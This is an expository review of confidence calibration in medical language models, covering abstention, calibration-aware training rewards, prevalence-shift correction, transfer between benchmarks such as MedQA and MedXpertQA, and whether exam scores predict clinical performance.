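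An error rate measured on one sample may be low by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore give a procedure that finds a threshold for a chosen maximum error rate and a chosen degree of certainty. For each of a series of thresholds, it calculates the highest true error rate that is compatible with the errors observed. On a standard set of small photographs, they asked for an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% certainty. The system gave answers for 85% of the new images and got 1.5% of those wrong.

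For a single threshold fixed in advance, 59 labelled answers without an error are enough to claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Qwen made 55 errors in 563 answers, an observed rate of 9.8%, which would support a claim that its error rate is below about 12%. The acceptable limit depends on how much an error could harm the patient. Like conformal prediction, this procedure assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones.

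Another approach is to let the model decide whether to answer. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) gave models the option to decline questions from MedQA and AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. In some versions, they also removed details needed to reach the answer. Even accurate models often failed to decline when they should have. Worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning made little difference, and larger models were not consistently better.

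Adding an option to decline made most models less certain, as measured by the size of their conformal sets, and the effect was larger than that of removing clinical details. Part of this may be arithmetic, because the extra option takes probability from the others and can enter the set itself. Still, if a model's uncertainty rises more when an option is added than when clinical facts are missing, that uncertainty is a poor guide to when the model should abstain.

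### Training a model to state its confidence

Recalibration and abstention depend on the information already in the model's confidence, but further training can in principle add to it. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

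Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to include the Brier score. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with 90% confidence and −0.01 with 10%. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, and that reward is *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, which rewards correctness, the model could earn a perfect reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

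Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on general-knowledge questions with supporting paragraphs. Compared with the usual reward, the new reward cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%, and replies grew from 92 to 249 tokens on average because the model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.21, down from 0.46 with the usual reward but still large.

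Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, used the same kind of training and tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MedQA, MedXpertQA and a general benchmark. After training, a small Qwen model that output one confidence figure still had an average ECE of 0.318. When it had to output a probability for every option, the ECE was 0.180, with almost the same accuracy. Much of this gain needed no training. Prompting GPT-4.1 for a probability for every option cut its ECE from 0.263 to 0.136 and raised its AUROC from 0.648 to 0.760.

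Models tend to state their confidence using a few round figures, which hinders this kind of training because a model cannot be rewarded for a confidence level it never produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes first showing the model examples with a wider range of confidence figures. But when Damani and colleagues used a first stage like this before training on mathematics, calibration on other subjects improved while accuracy on them fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without that stage.

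In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to state their confidence on questions about medical images. They had each model answer every training question ten times and used the share of correct answers as the target for its confidence on that question. They repeated this with the image blacked out and with different wrong options, so that the models would learn to lower their confidence when the evidence was missing.

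MedGemma's average ECE over three benchmarks fell from 0.416 to 0.155, and its AUROC rose from 0.549 to 0.693. On the benchmark used for training, its AUROC rose from 0.628 to 0.926, but its ECE worsened from 0.146 to 0.184. The training also pulled confidence towards 50%, which probably left the model underconfident on questions it now answered correctly 80% of the time.

On the image questions in MedXpertQA, MedGemma's ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.184, but its AUROC was 0.514, about chance level. The training lowered the model's confidence there without making it better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which is no more than temperature scaling could have done. Training on confidence can also make answers less accurate. When Senoglu and colleagues left out the part of the objective that keeps the model's answers close to its original ones, accuracy fell by 15 points on one of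 the benchmarks not used in training.

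## Does calibration carry over from one kind of medical text to another?

Calibration usually carries over only in part. On new medical text, a model's confidence scores are often still higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but they are consistently too high or too low. Rescaling them using labelled cases from the new setting can correct this. On some harder questions, the scores also fail to rank right answers above wrong ones, which rescaling cannot fix.

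### What changes between one text and another

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), a paper on using classifiers to estimate how common something is, describes three changes that can impair a classifier's performance and notes that they can occur together.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs. For example, a model calibrated on discharge summaries has to read the shorthand of triage notes.
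- **Prior-probability shift** is a change in prevalence. A model calibrated on a specialist ward, where the disease is common, moves to a general practice, where it is rare.
- **Concept drift** is a change in the correct label for the same input. If a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, some notes that used to count as sepsis no longer do.

Calibration is an average over inputs, so a change in the mix of inputs can make a model miscalibrated even if it handles each kind of input exactly as before. The model in the earlier example was right on 95% of cardiology questions and 65% of dermatology questions, so a different mix of the two is enough to miscalibrate it.

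Benchmarks also differ in difficulty, in how much information they give and in answer format. If a model is guessing at random, its confidence should be 25% with four options and 10% with ten. Fitting a correction on four-option questions gives no reason to lower confidence below 25%, so the correction may leave confidence too high when the model guesses on a ten-option test.

Measured calibration also depends on how answers are marked. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that, in tests on general questions, requiring an exact match with the reference answer lowered average accuracy from 49.3% to 38.7%. With the same answers and confidence figures, an overconfident model would look about 11 points more overconfident under the stricter rule.

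### Correcting for a different prevalence

A change in prevalence is the only one of these changes that a simple formula can correct. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability of pneumonia from clinical notes. Its developers calibrated it in a hospital where 30% of patients had pneumonia, and a second hospital wants to use it on a group of patients in which 5% do.

The formula uses odds, which are a probability divided by 1 minus that probability. If *x* is the note, *D* means that the patient has pneumonia and π is the prevalence, Bayes' theorem gives

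$$\frac{P(D\mid x)}{P(\text{not } D\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid D)}{P(x\mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first ratio on the right is how much more often such a note occurs among patients with pneumonia than among patients without it. If that ratio is the same in both hospitals, only the second ratio changes, so

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

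A probability of 80% is odds of 4. The prevalence odds are 0.429 in the first hospital and 0.053 in the second, and dividing the second by the first gives 0.123. The new odds are 4 × 0.123 = 0.49, which is a probability of about 33%.

Counting patients gives the same result. Suppose that among 1,000 patients in the first hospital, 150 have notes that the classifier scores at 80%, and 120 of them have pneumonia. Such notes then belong to 40% of the 300 patients with pneumonia and about 4% of the 700 without it. If the same percentages hold among 1,000 patients in the second hospital, 20 of the 50 with pneumonia and about 41 of the 950 without it have such notes. Pneumonia is therefore present in 20 of these 61 patients, or 33%.

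The correction can change the label as well as the confidence. For the same note, the prediction changes from "pneumonia" with 80% confidence to "no pneumonia" with 67% confidence. The correction lowers every patient's log-odds by the same amount, here 2.1, so the order of the patients' risks stays the same. In effect, it is Platt scaling with *a* fixed at 1.

The formula assumes that notes about patients with pneumonia are similar at both hospitals, and that notes about patients without it are too. That assumption fails if the second hospital sees people earlier, when their symptoms are milder, or if many of its patients without pneumonia have heart failure, which can look like pneumonia in the notes. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which proposes a version of this correction for medical images, still calls validation on data from the new setting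 indispensable.

*ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction on models that predict, before the laboratory result arrives, whether bacteria will resist an antibiotic. The models use structured records, not text. The researchers trained them on three of four US hospital systems and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each system. The correction lowered the mean ECE from 0.044 to 0.033 and helped in 15 of 20 comparisons. Where prevalence differed from the training data by at least 3 percentage points, the mean ECE fell from 0.061 to 0.037.

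These gains are small partly because the four systems had similar resistance rates. To test a larger gap, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues resampled the predictions until 40% of the cases were resistant. The correction then cut the median ECE from 0.20 to 0.06. But resampling changes only the prevalence, so the formula's assumption was guaranteed to hold. In the tests on real hospitals, they also gave the correction the exact prevalence at the new site, which a hospital would normally have to estimate from older data.

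A hospital can estimate the prevalence from labelled cases. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) chooses the constant that makes the average corrected prediction equal the prevalence in a labelled pilot group, instead of using the formula. If the outcome is an event within two years, collecting those labels takes two years.

Another method needs no labels. It corrects the predictions using a guessed prevalence, takes the average of the corrected predictions as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. It relies on the classifier being calibrated. In simulations for *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), the estimated prevalence became less accurate as calibration worsened, especially when the model was underconfident, but it was still much closer to the true prevalence than the original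 prevalence was.

### From one exam to another

A question-answering model has no single condition whose prevalence could change, so researchers have to measure directly whether its calibration transfers. In *MedBayes-Lite*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models on MedMCQA, the Indian entrance-exam questions, and tested them on MedQA. Questions in both datasets have four answer options.

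| Model | ECE, MedMCQA | ECE, MedQA | ECE after temperature scaling, MedMCQA | ECE after temperature scaling, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 0.255 | 0.325 | 0.081 | 0.094 |
| BioBERT | 0.317 | 0.410 | 0.085 | 0.162 |

With temperature scaling, PubMedBERT's answers above a confidence threshold of 0.7 were right 72% of the time on MedMCQA but only 58% of the time on MedQA. A user who had chosen the threshold on MedMCQA would therefore have released more wrong answers on MedQA than expected. The drop in accuracy barely changed the ECE because only 11% of the MedQA answers were above the threshold, so by that measure calibration appears to transfer almost perfectly.

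BioBERT did worse. On MedQA, only 3.4% of its answers were above the threshold, and 18% of those were right, a lower rate than random guessing would achieve. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so the size of these errors is weak evidence about newer systems.

### From exam cases to hospital admissions

Li and colleagues tested transfer between MedQA and MIMIC, a collection of real hospital records, in both directions. They measure the model's confidence before it answers. The prompt contains some of the information in a case, and the model has to judge whether it is enough, with the options A for "answer now" and S for "seek more information". The confidence is the probability of A, rescaled so that the probabilities of A and S add up to 1.

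To train this confidence, the researchers made several versions of each case. All versions included the patient's history but differed in which examination findings, images and other test results they added. The model answered each version ten times. If seven answers were right, training pushed its confidence on that version towards 70%.

The MIMIC cases were 200 emergency admissions for appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis or pancreatitis, and the model had to choose among those four diagnoses. For the 209 MedQA cases, which came from exam questions, the model had to name the diagnosis in its own words, and a second model graded the answer. The transfer test used one model, Qwen3.5-9B, with 60 admissions and 63 exam cases held back for testing.

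The table compares the untrained model, the model trained on the other set of cases, the model trained on the same set, and the untrained model with its confidence adjusted by Platt scaling on the same set. The Brier scores measure the squared gap between confidence and the share of ten answers that were right, so they are not comparable with Brier scores based on single answers.

| Tested on | Measure | Untrained | Trained on the other set | Trained on the same set | Platt scaling on the same set |
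|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Brier | 0.124 | 0.167 | 0.098 | 0.110 |
| MIMIC | AUROC | 0.689 | 0.746 | 0.819 | 0.689 |
| MedQA | Brier | 0.268 | 0.189 | 0.107 | 0.134 |
| MedQA | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.815 | 0.746 |

Training on either set improved the ranking on the other, by a little under half as much as training and testing on the same set did. The model therefore learned something about which findings settle a diagnosis that was useful beyond its training cases.

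The model's confidence did not adjust to the new kind of text. It answered 81% of the MIMIC hospital test cases and 50% of the MedQA ones correctly, but its confidence stayed near the success rate of the cases it had trained on. If its average confidence on the MIMIC cases was still 50%, the 31-point gap between confidence and accuracy would account for 0.096 of the Brier score of 0.167, more than half.

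In the other direction, training on hospital cases improved the Brier score on MedQA from 0.268 to 0.189. The untrained model was so overconfident on MedQA that this training reduced its overconfidence but did not eliminate it, so the improvement is not evidence that the level transferred.

Platt scaling fits only two numbers, but when fitted to cases from the setting being tested, it gave a better Brier score than full training on the other setting (0.110 against 0.167 on MIMIC, and 0.134 against 0.189 on MedQA). Its ranking was worse. Training on one set and then rescaling with cases from the other might give the benefits of both, but Li and colleagues did not report that combination.

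The experiment does not show why the level shifted. The two sets differ in text, diseases and difficulty, and a model choosing among four diseases can be right by luck far more often than one naming a disease without a list. The researchers also put both sets into the same structured layout, which makes transfer easier than it would be with raw notes. The gains in AUROC are uncertain because 60 patients is a small sample.

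Calibration may carry over better when models are trained on a wider range of subjects. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training models to state their confidence on a mix of general-knowledge and mathematics questions. Both calibration and discrimination then improved on three question sets outside the training data, including MetaMedQA, a medical benchmark.

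### When information is missing

The exam cases that Li and colleagues used normally contain what a doctor needs to reach the diagnosis, but patients' records often lack some of that information, which makes models less accurate. *MedClarify* (2026) hid one kind of information at a time from published cases and exam questions. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results, 16.6 without imaging, and about 7 without symptoms or without examination findings. Ren and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 rose roughly linearly as they added relevant facts.

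A model that is calibrated on complete cases stays calibrated on incomplete ones only if its confidence falls as much as its accuracy does. Li and colleagues describe a MedQA case in which a two-day-old boy has green vomit and a swollen abdomen and has not passed his first stool. He has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells, and only a biopsy confirms it.

From the history alone, the model named the correct disease in 20% of its answers, but its confidence before training was 96%. With an X-ray added, it was right 40% of the time and its confidence was 99%. After training, its confidence was 50% on the history alone, 51% with the X-ray, and 97% with the biopsy as well. Its confidence on the history alone is still too high, but it now rises when the biopsy makes the diagnosis clear.

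Training on complete cases alone did not produce this behaviour. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on complete MIMIC cases and tested it on complete and incomplete ones, its Brier score was 0.130, no better than the untrained model's 0.124. Training on both kinds of case gave a score of 0.098. Calibration can therefore fail to transfer even within one hospital's records if some are less complete than those used for training.

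### From licensing questions to specialist questions

She and her colleagues studied confidence so they could use it to decide when a model should look something up. In their system, the model first answers from memory, and its confidence is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options. If the confidence is high, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise, it retrieves five documents and the model answers again.

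On 500 MedQA questions, letting Qwen2.5-32B look up information raised its accuracy by only 2.4 points. On 500 specialist questions from MedXpertQA, it raised accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%. But the model's confidence was a good guide to which answers needed checking only on MedQA, where its AUROC was 0.781. On MedXpertQA the AUROC was 0.506, close to chance, and looking up every question worked best.

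Other measures of confidence did not help. On 200 MedXpertQA questions, four of the five measures had an AUROC of about 0.39, so confidence tended to be higher on wrong answers. The fifth, agreement among five sampled answers, had an AUROC of 0.522, barely above chance, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

She and colleagues report that five corrections also failed, though one of the five rows in their results is the uncorrected signal. Two of the other four could not have succeeded. One keeps the answers in their original order, so its AUROC stays at 0.506, and the other reverses the order, which gives 0.494. A third, which weights each question by its resemblance to MedQA, scored 0.503. The last, which combines these ideas, scored 0.507.

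The model scored 14.8% on MedXpertQA, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. If it knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, it knew about 27 of the 500 answers and guessed another 47 correctly. Confidence cannot distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even an ideal confidence measure would have had an AUROC of only about 0.68. The model's low accuracy therefore explains much of the fall from 0.781 to 0.506. It doesn't explain all of it, because the 95% confidence interval around 0.506 runs from about 0.43 to 0.58, which is entirely below 0.68.

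MedXpertQA's filtering, described earlier, probably explains some of the rest, because it left an unusual number of questions with a tempting wrong answer.

The paper gives three AUROCs for the same confidence signal on MedXpertQA: 0.506, 0.45, and 0.391 on the 200-question sample. Sampling could produce differences of this size, but She and colleagues don't explain them. The paper also reports that retrieval raised accuracy on MedQA by 2.4 points, but retrieval corrected 23 answers and made 17 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 6 in 500, or 1.2 points. The confidence signal would not be useful at any of the three AUROCs, so the main finding holds, but the exact figures are unreliable.

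The stronger evidence comes from five larger models, which She and colleagues asked to state their confidence on 200 questions from each benchmark.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | Wrong on MedQA | MedQA AUROC | MedXpertQA accuracy | MedXpertQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 11 | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 10 | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 26 | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
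| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 8 | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 18 | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

These models scored well above chance on MedXpertQA, so guessing cannot explain their result, though it partly explains the result for Qwen2.5-32B. The samples also contain many right answers and many wrong ones. For Qwen3.7-Plus, the interval around 0.614 is roughly 0.54 to 0.69, so its confidence was still somewhat informative.

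The MedQA figures are much less reliable because they are based on 8 to 26 wrong answers. Even so, the fall between the two benchmarks is too large to be due to chance for the first three models. The other two showed no clear ability to rank their answers on MedQA, so their results provide little evidence about transfer.

Difficulty may not be the whole explanation. On medical questions from MMLU-Pro, a general benchmark, Qwen3.7-Plus was right 93.5% of the time, almost as often as on MedQA, but its AUROC was 0.649. That AUROC is based on only 13 wrong answers. Qwen2.5-32B had a higher AUROC on those questions (0.891) than on MedQA.

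She and colleagues found a failure in ranking, which recalibration cannot repair. Li and colleagues did not find this failure when moving between exam and hospital cases. Because She and colleagues measured only ranking, their results do not show whether the models were overconfident on MedXpertQA.

### Does the best calibration method stay the best?

A calibration method that works well everywhere would help developers who cannot calibrate a model for every setting. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods that work well on one dataset also work well on another, using models that classify medical images, namely retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. It ranked seven calibration methods by ECE on one dataset, then on a different dataset of the same kind of image.

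Kendall's correlation between the two rankings is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. It averaged −0.06 over 30 comparisons. Seventeen of the correlations were negative, 13 were positive, and none of the positive ones was statistically significant. With only seven methods to rank, a correlation has to be above about 0.6 to be significant, so a single comparison proves little. But if methods that placed high in one ranking tended to place high in the other, the average over 30 comparisons should have been clearly above zero.

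The researchers' own calibration method had the lowest ECE in 10 of 12 settings when the test images came from the original dataset, but in only 4 of 12 when they came from elsewhere. For one retina model, it cut the ECE from 3.5% to 2.4% on the original data but raised it from 15.4% to 23.7% on new data.

Calibration also worsened in one case where accuracy improved. A chest X-ray model called MedCLIP was right 66% of the time on the original images and 79% on the new ones, but its ECE rose from 24% to 29%. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the worse calibration.

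Sharifdeen and colleagues did not study text or question answering. The ranking of methods was somewhat more stable for some closely related datasets and under other measures of calibration error. Their results give a reason to retest a method on new text, but they don't prove that it will fail there.

### Does training on medical text help?

Further training on medical text can make calibration worse, even though it exposes a model to more of that kind of text. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared the general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of the same model fine-tuned on medical data. In one test, the models chose the meaning of a term in a patient's note from five definitions. In the other, they judged whether a term was jargon that a layperson would be unlikely to understand.

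The general model was more accurate than UltraMedical on both tests (76.1% against 74.1% on definitions, and 58.8% against 53.1% on spotting jargon), though the difference on definitions could be due to chance. UltraMedical was also more overconfident on both. On the jargon test, it got 368 terms wrong that the general model got right, and 367 of these were ordinary terms that it labelled as jargon. Its average margin on these errors corresponds to about 95% confidence. When only the general model was wrong, its average margin corresponds to about 84%.

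*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) makes a similar comparison on questions about patients' records. Gemma-3-27B and its medical counterpart, MedGemma-27B, had similar accuracy, but the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin was 0.28 for Gemma and 0.71 for MedGemma. The largest gap can come from a bin with very few answers, so this measure is less stable than ECE.

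Results for image questions are mixed. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an average ECE of 44.3% for the medical model LLaVA-Med, against 32.7% and 27.7% for two general models. They suggested that medical fine-tuning may harm calibration, but a second medical model, MedVLM-R1, had the lowest ECE of the four, at 25.6%. The models also had different starting points, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of medical training. In Sharifdeen and colleagues' image tests, models trained on medical images and text were generally better calibrated than general models. The main exception was MedCLIP on chest X-rays.

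The kind of fine-tuning may matter more for calibration than its subject matter. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after general training to follow instructions. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 13.1.

*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) offers the explanation that fine-tuning on facts a model already knows tends to make it overconfident, because its confidence keeps rising while its knowledge does not. Training on new facts, by contrast, helps calibration. If that is right, further training on familiar exam questions would harm a strong general model's calibration more than training on material it has not seen. Either way, calling a model "medical" is not evidence that its confidence is well calibrated on medical text.

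### Why transfer between benchmarks is not evidence about patients

A successful transfer test shows only that calibration held despite the differences between two sets of cases. MedQA and MedMCQA come from different countries and exams, but the question writers for both gave each question one best answer, listed it among the options and normally supplied the facts needed to choose it. A model could be perfectly calibrated on both and still be overconfident about a patient whose blood test results are not back yet.

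Hospital records remove some of these limits but can add others. Li and colleagues chose 50 admissions for each of four diseases, including appendicitis, so every patient had one of the four and a quarter had appendicitis. In an emergency department, many people with abdominal pain have none of these diseases. If 5% had appendicitis, the prevalence correction would reduce a calibrated 90% probability of appendicitis to about 59%. This figure assumes that everyone else in the department resembles a patient with one of the other three diseases.

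Calibration that carries over from one kind of text to another can still be misleading. MedJev, the small open model described earlier, was nearly as well calibrated on published diagnostic vignettes as on MedQA, but it greatly overestimated hospital patients' risk of death.

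## Why does a high exam score not establish clinical reliability?

Calibrating a model on MedQA matches its confidence to how often it agrees with the exam's answer key. This helps patients only if the exam measures an ability that doctors need at work. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how to tell whether a test measures what it is meant to, because they use tests to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or depression. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies their methods to MedQA.

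### What makes a test valid

Psychologists call the thing they want to measure a construct. Under the classical theory, a test of a construct needs three kinds of validity. Alaa and colleagues illustrate these with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s.

Content validity is how well the questions cover the subject. A 1982 study found that a depression inventory covered six of the nine official criteria for depression at the time, only partly covered changes in sleep and eating, and left out agitation. MedQA has good content validity for a hospital if its questions cover the conditions the hospital's patients have and the decisions its doctors make.

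Criterion validity is how well scores match an outcome outside the test. Researchers have compared scores on the inventory with psychiatrists' diagnoses and later suicide attempts. For MedQA, a natural outcome is a model's accuracy on real patients' cases.

A test has construct validity in the narrow sense if differences in its scores come from differences in the construct it is meant to measure. Its scores should then correlate with other measures of the same construct but not with measures of unrelated ones. For example, a model should do better on MedQA if it knows more medicine, but not if it is only better at programming.

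In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that content, criterion and construct validity are all evidence for one broader kind of construct validity, and that researchers validate an interpretation of a score, not the test itself. On this view, a MedQA score could be good evidence that a model can recall textbook medicine but poor evidence that it can diagnose patients.

### An exam designed for people

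The United States medical licensing examination tests whether people have the basic knowledge they need before they practise medicine. Its designers refined it over decades by observing how people performed. Alaa and colleagues compare it to the SAT, a college admission test used as a proxy for how well students will do at college. They see no compelling reason to assume that the licensing exam is a proxy for the same things when a model takes it.

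The exam can leave out much of a doctor's work because medical schools check the rest in other ways. Someone who passes has usually spent years examining patients under supervision, so the exam does not have to test whether they would try to wake a patient who seems unconscious. A language model can learn the written facts without that experience. The same score therefore supports fewer conclusions about a model than about a medical graduate.

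### From exam questions to hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA's criterion validity with records from a large academic medical centre. For each question, they found ten doctors' notes that named the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, in the assessment and plan section. They then tested whether seven models could reach the same decision from the notes.

The table shows each model's accuracy on MedQA and on the notes. The last two columns split the notes by whether the model had answered the matching MedQA question correctly. The final column is estimated from the other three, assuming they all cover the same questions.

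| Model | MedQA | All notes | Notes matched to questions it got right | Notes matched to questions it got wrong (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

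Every model scored lower on the notes than on MedQA, and MedQA scores did not predict which model would do best on the notes. Llama 3 came sixth on MedQA and first on the notes. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.04, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes, but leaving it out raises the correlation only to about 0.12. Seven models are too few to measure the correlation precisely. Alaa and colleagues call the relationship modest and, in their text, name GPT-4 as the top model on MedQA, although PMY MedLlama scored higher.

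Within a single model, MedQA answers were more informative about performance on the matching notes than the paper suggests. Alaa and colleagues compare accuracy on notes whose exam question the model answered correctly with accuracy on all notes, and conclude that a correct exam answer adds little. But the second group includes the first, which makes the difference look smaller. PMY MedLlama was right on 45% of notes after a correct exam answer and on roughly 9% after a wrong one. For GPT-4, the exam answer made almost no difference. Even after a correct exam answer, every model got at least 44% of the matching notes wrong.

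The experiment did not measure confidence, but it shows how misleading calibration on an exam could be. If PMY MedLlama were perfectly calibrated on MedQA, its confidence would average 75%. If its average confidence were the same on the notes, it would exceed the model's accuracy there by 39 percentage points.

The comparison has weaknesses. It counts an answer as correct if it agrees with what a doctor wrote, and a doctor's plan may list several drugs. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that a shared answer may not be the best sign that a question and a patient are similar. They present the work as a proof of concept, and newer models have replaced those they tested.

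Using software that recognises medical terms, they also found far more medical concepts in the notes than in MedQA's case descriptions, which contain only what is needed to answer the question. When they sorted the questions and notes by the kind of decision involved, MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment compared with the notes.

### How much do the answer options help?

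Exam questions list the possible answers, which doctors do not have when they see a patient. This difference alone could explain much of the fall in accuracy. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models on 2,576 exam questions, with and without the answer options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. GPT-5.6 Luna, the most accurate model without options, fell from about 90% to about 66%.

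That average drop of 31 points occurred with the same patients and questions, yet it is larger than the 25-point gap between MedQA and the hospital notes. The missing options may therefore have mattered more than the messiness of real notes.

Part of the 31 points comes from the test itself. A question that asks which of several statements is true has no single answer without the list. The grader, another language model, also had to mark an answer wrong if it differed from the key, even if a doctor might accept it. An independent expert checked 50 of the grader's decisions and agreed with 49, but those decisions were about whether an answer matched the key, not whether it was medically reasonable.

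Answer options also make small models look closer to large ones. The larger model from each company led the smaller one by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 points without them. A hospital that chooses a small model because its exam score is nearly as good may lose more accuracy than it expects. The two models trained for medicine, both versions of MedGemma, lost the most points without options (37.6 and 40.0).

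### Do exam scores predict results in clinical studies?

Kim and Yoon studied criterion validity on a larger scale. They collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. Each study compared at least three models on a medical task. For each task, they compared how the models ranked on it with how they ranked on various benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Average rank correlation with task results |
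|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical licensing questions | 0.588 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.540 |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 0.539 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.524 |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 0.390 |

Of the 15 benchmarks tested, MedQA was the best predictor, but a programming test did nearly as well. Much of MedQA's predictive power therefore probably comes from general ability, since more capable models tend to do better at everything.

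MedQA also correlated more strongly with general benchmarks (0.87 on average) than with other medical benchmarks (0.81). A test that mainly measured medical knowledge should show the opposite pattern. The comparison is imperfect because MMLU, one of the general benchmarks, includes medical subjects.

Multiple-choice tests produced 66% of the study results that Kim and Yoon describe as real-world clinical performance. About 39% of the results came from quizzes or board exam questions, and another 39% came from written case descriptions. The correlation between MedQA scores and these results is therefore partly a correlation between exams.

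Correlation with MedQA varied more with the source of a task's questions than with the task's format. It was 0.76 for board exams and 0.54 for case descriptions, compared with 0.60 for multiple-choice tasks and 0.55 for tasks on which people rated the answers.

The correlation depended most on the kind of task. It was 0.70 for diagnosis, 0.52 for answering patients' questions and 0.48 for managing a patient's overall care. It was only 0.28 for extracting specific information from clinical text, a task similar to what a medical text classifier does. A hospital that wants software to label its notes can therefore learn little from a MedQA score. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) therefore recommends reporting scores by kind of task instead of averaging them.

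These correlations are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because only 3.6 models were compared per task on average. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so chance can substantially change an average over a few tasks.

Kim and Yoon also lacked 42.4% of the medical benchmark scores and 40.6% of the general ones, so they estimated the missing scores from the same models' scores on similar benchmarks. When they tested this method by hiding a tenth of the known medical scores, the estimates were off by only about 2 points on average. But filling gaps this way makes similar benchmarks look more alike, so small differences between them mean little.

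The correlations also come from models ranging from small, weak ones to GPT-4o, so they are little help in choosing among current leaders, whose MedQA scores are only a few points apart. And they reflect only the order of the models. Two models could keep the same order in a clinic while both make far more errors there than on the exam.

### When the right answer is not on the list

Another way to find out what an exam score measures is to change the questions in a way that should not matter to someone who understands them. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of them.

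All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, but the paper's text and table don't match on which model lost how much. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost least, are trained to reason at length before answering.

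Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through each case would have kept its score, because the patient and the medicine had not changed. But the altered questions were also harder. A model that is only fairly sure of an answer to an ordinary question can choose it because the others look worse, while on an altered question it has to be sure enough to reject every medical option. Doctors might lose marks for the same reason, but the study did not test any. The results therefore don't show whether the scores fell because the models relied on pattern matching or because the questions were harder. They do show that the original scores depended on the right answer being on the list.

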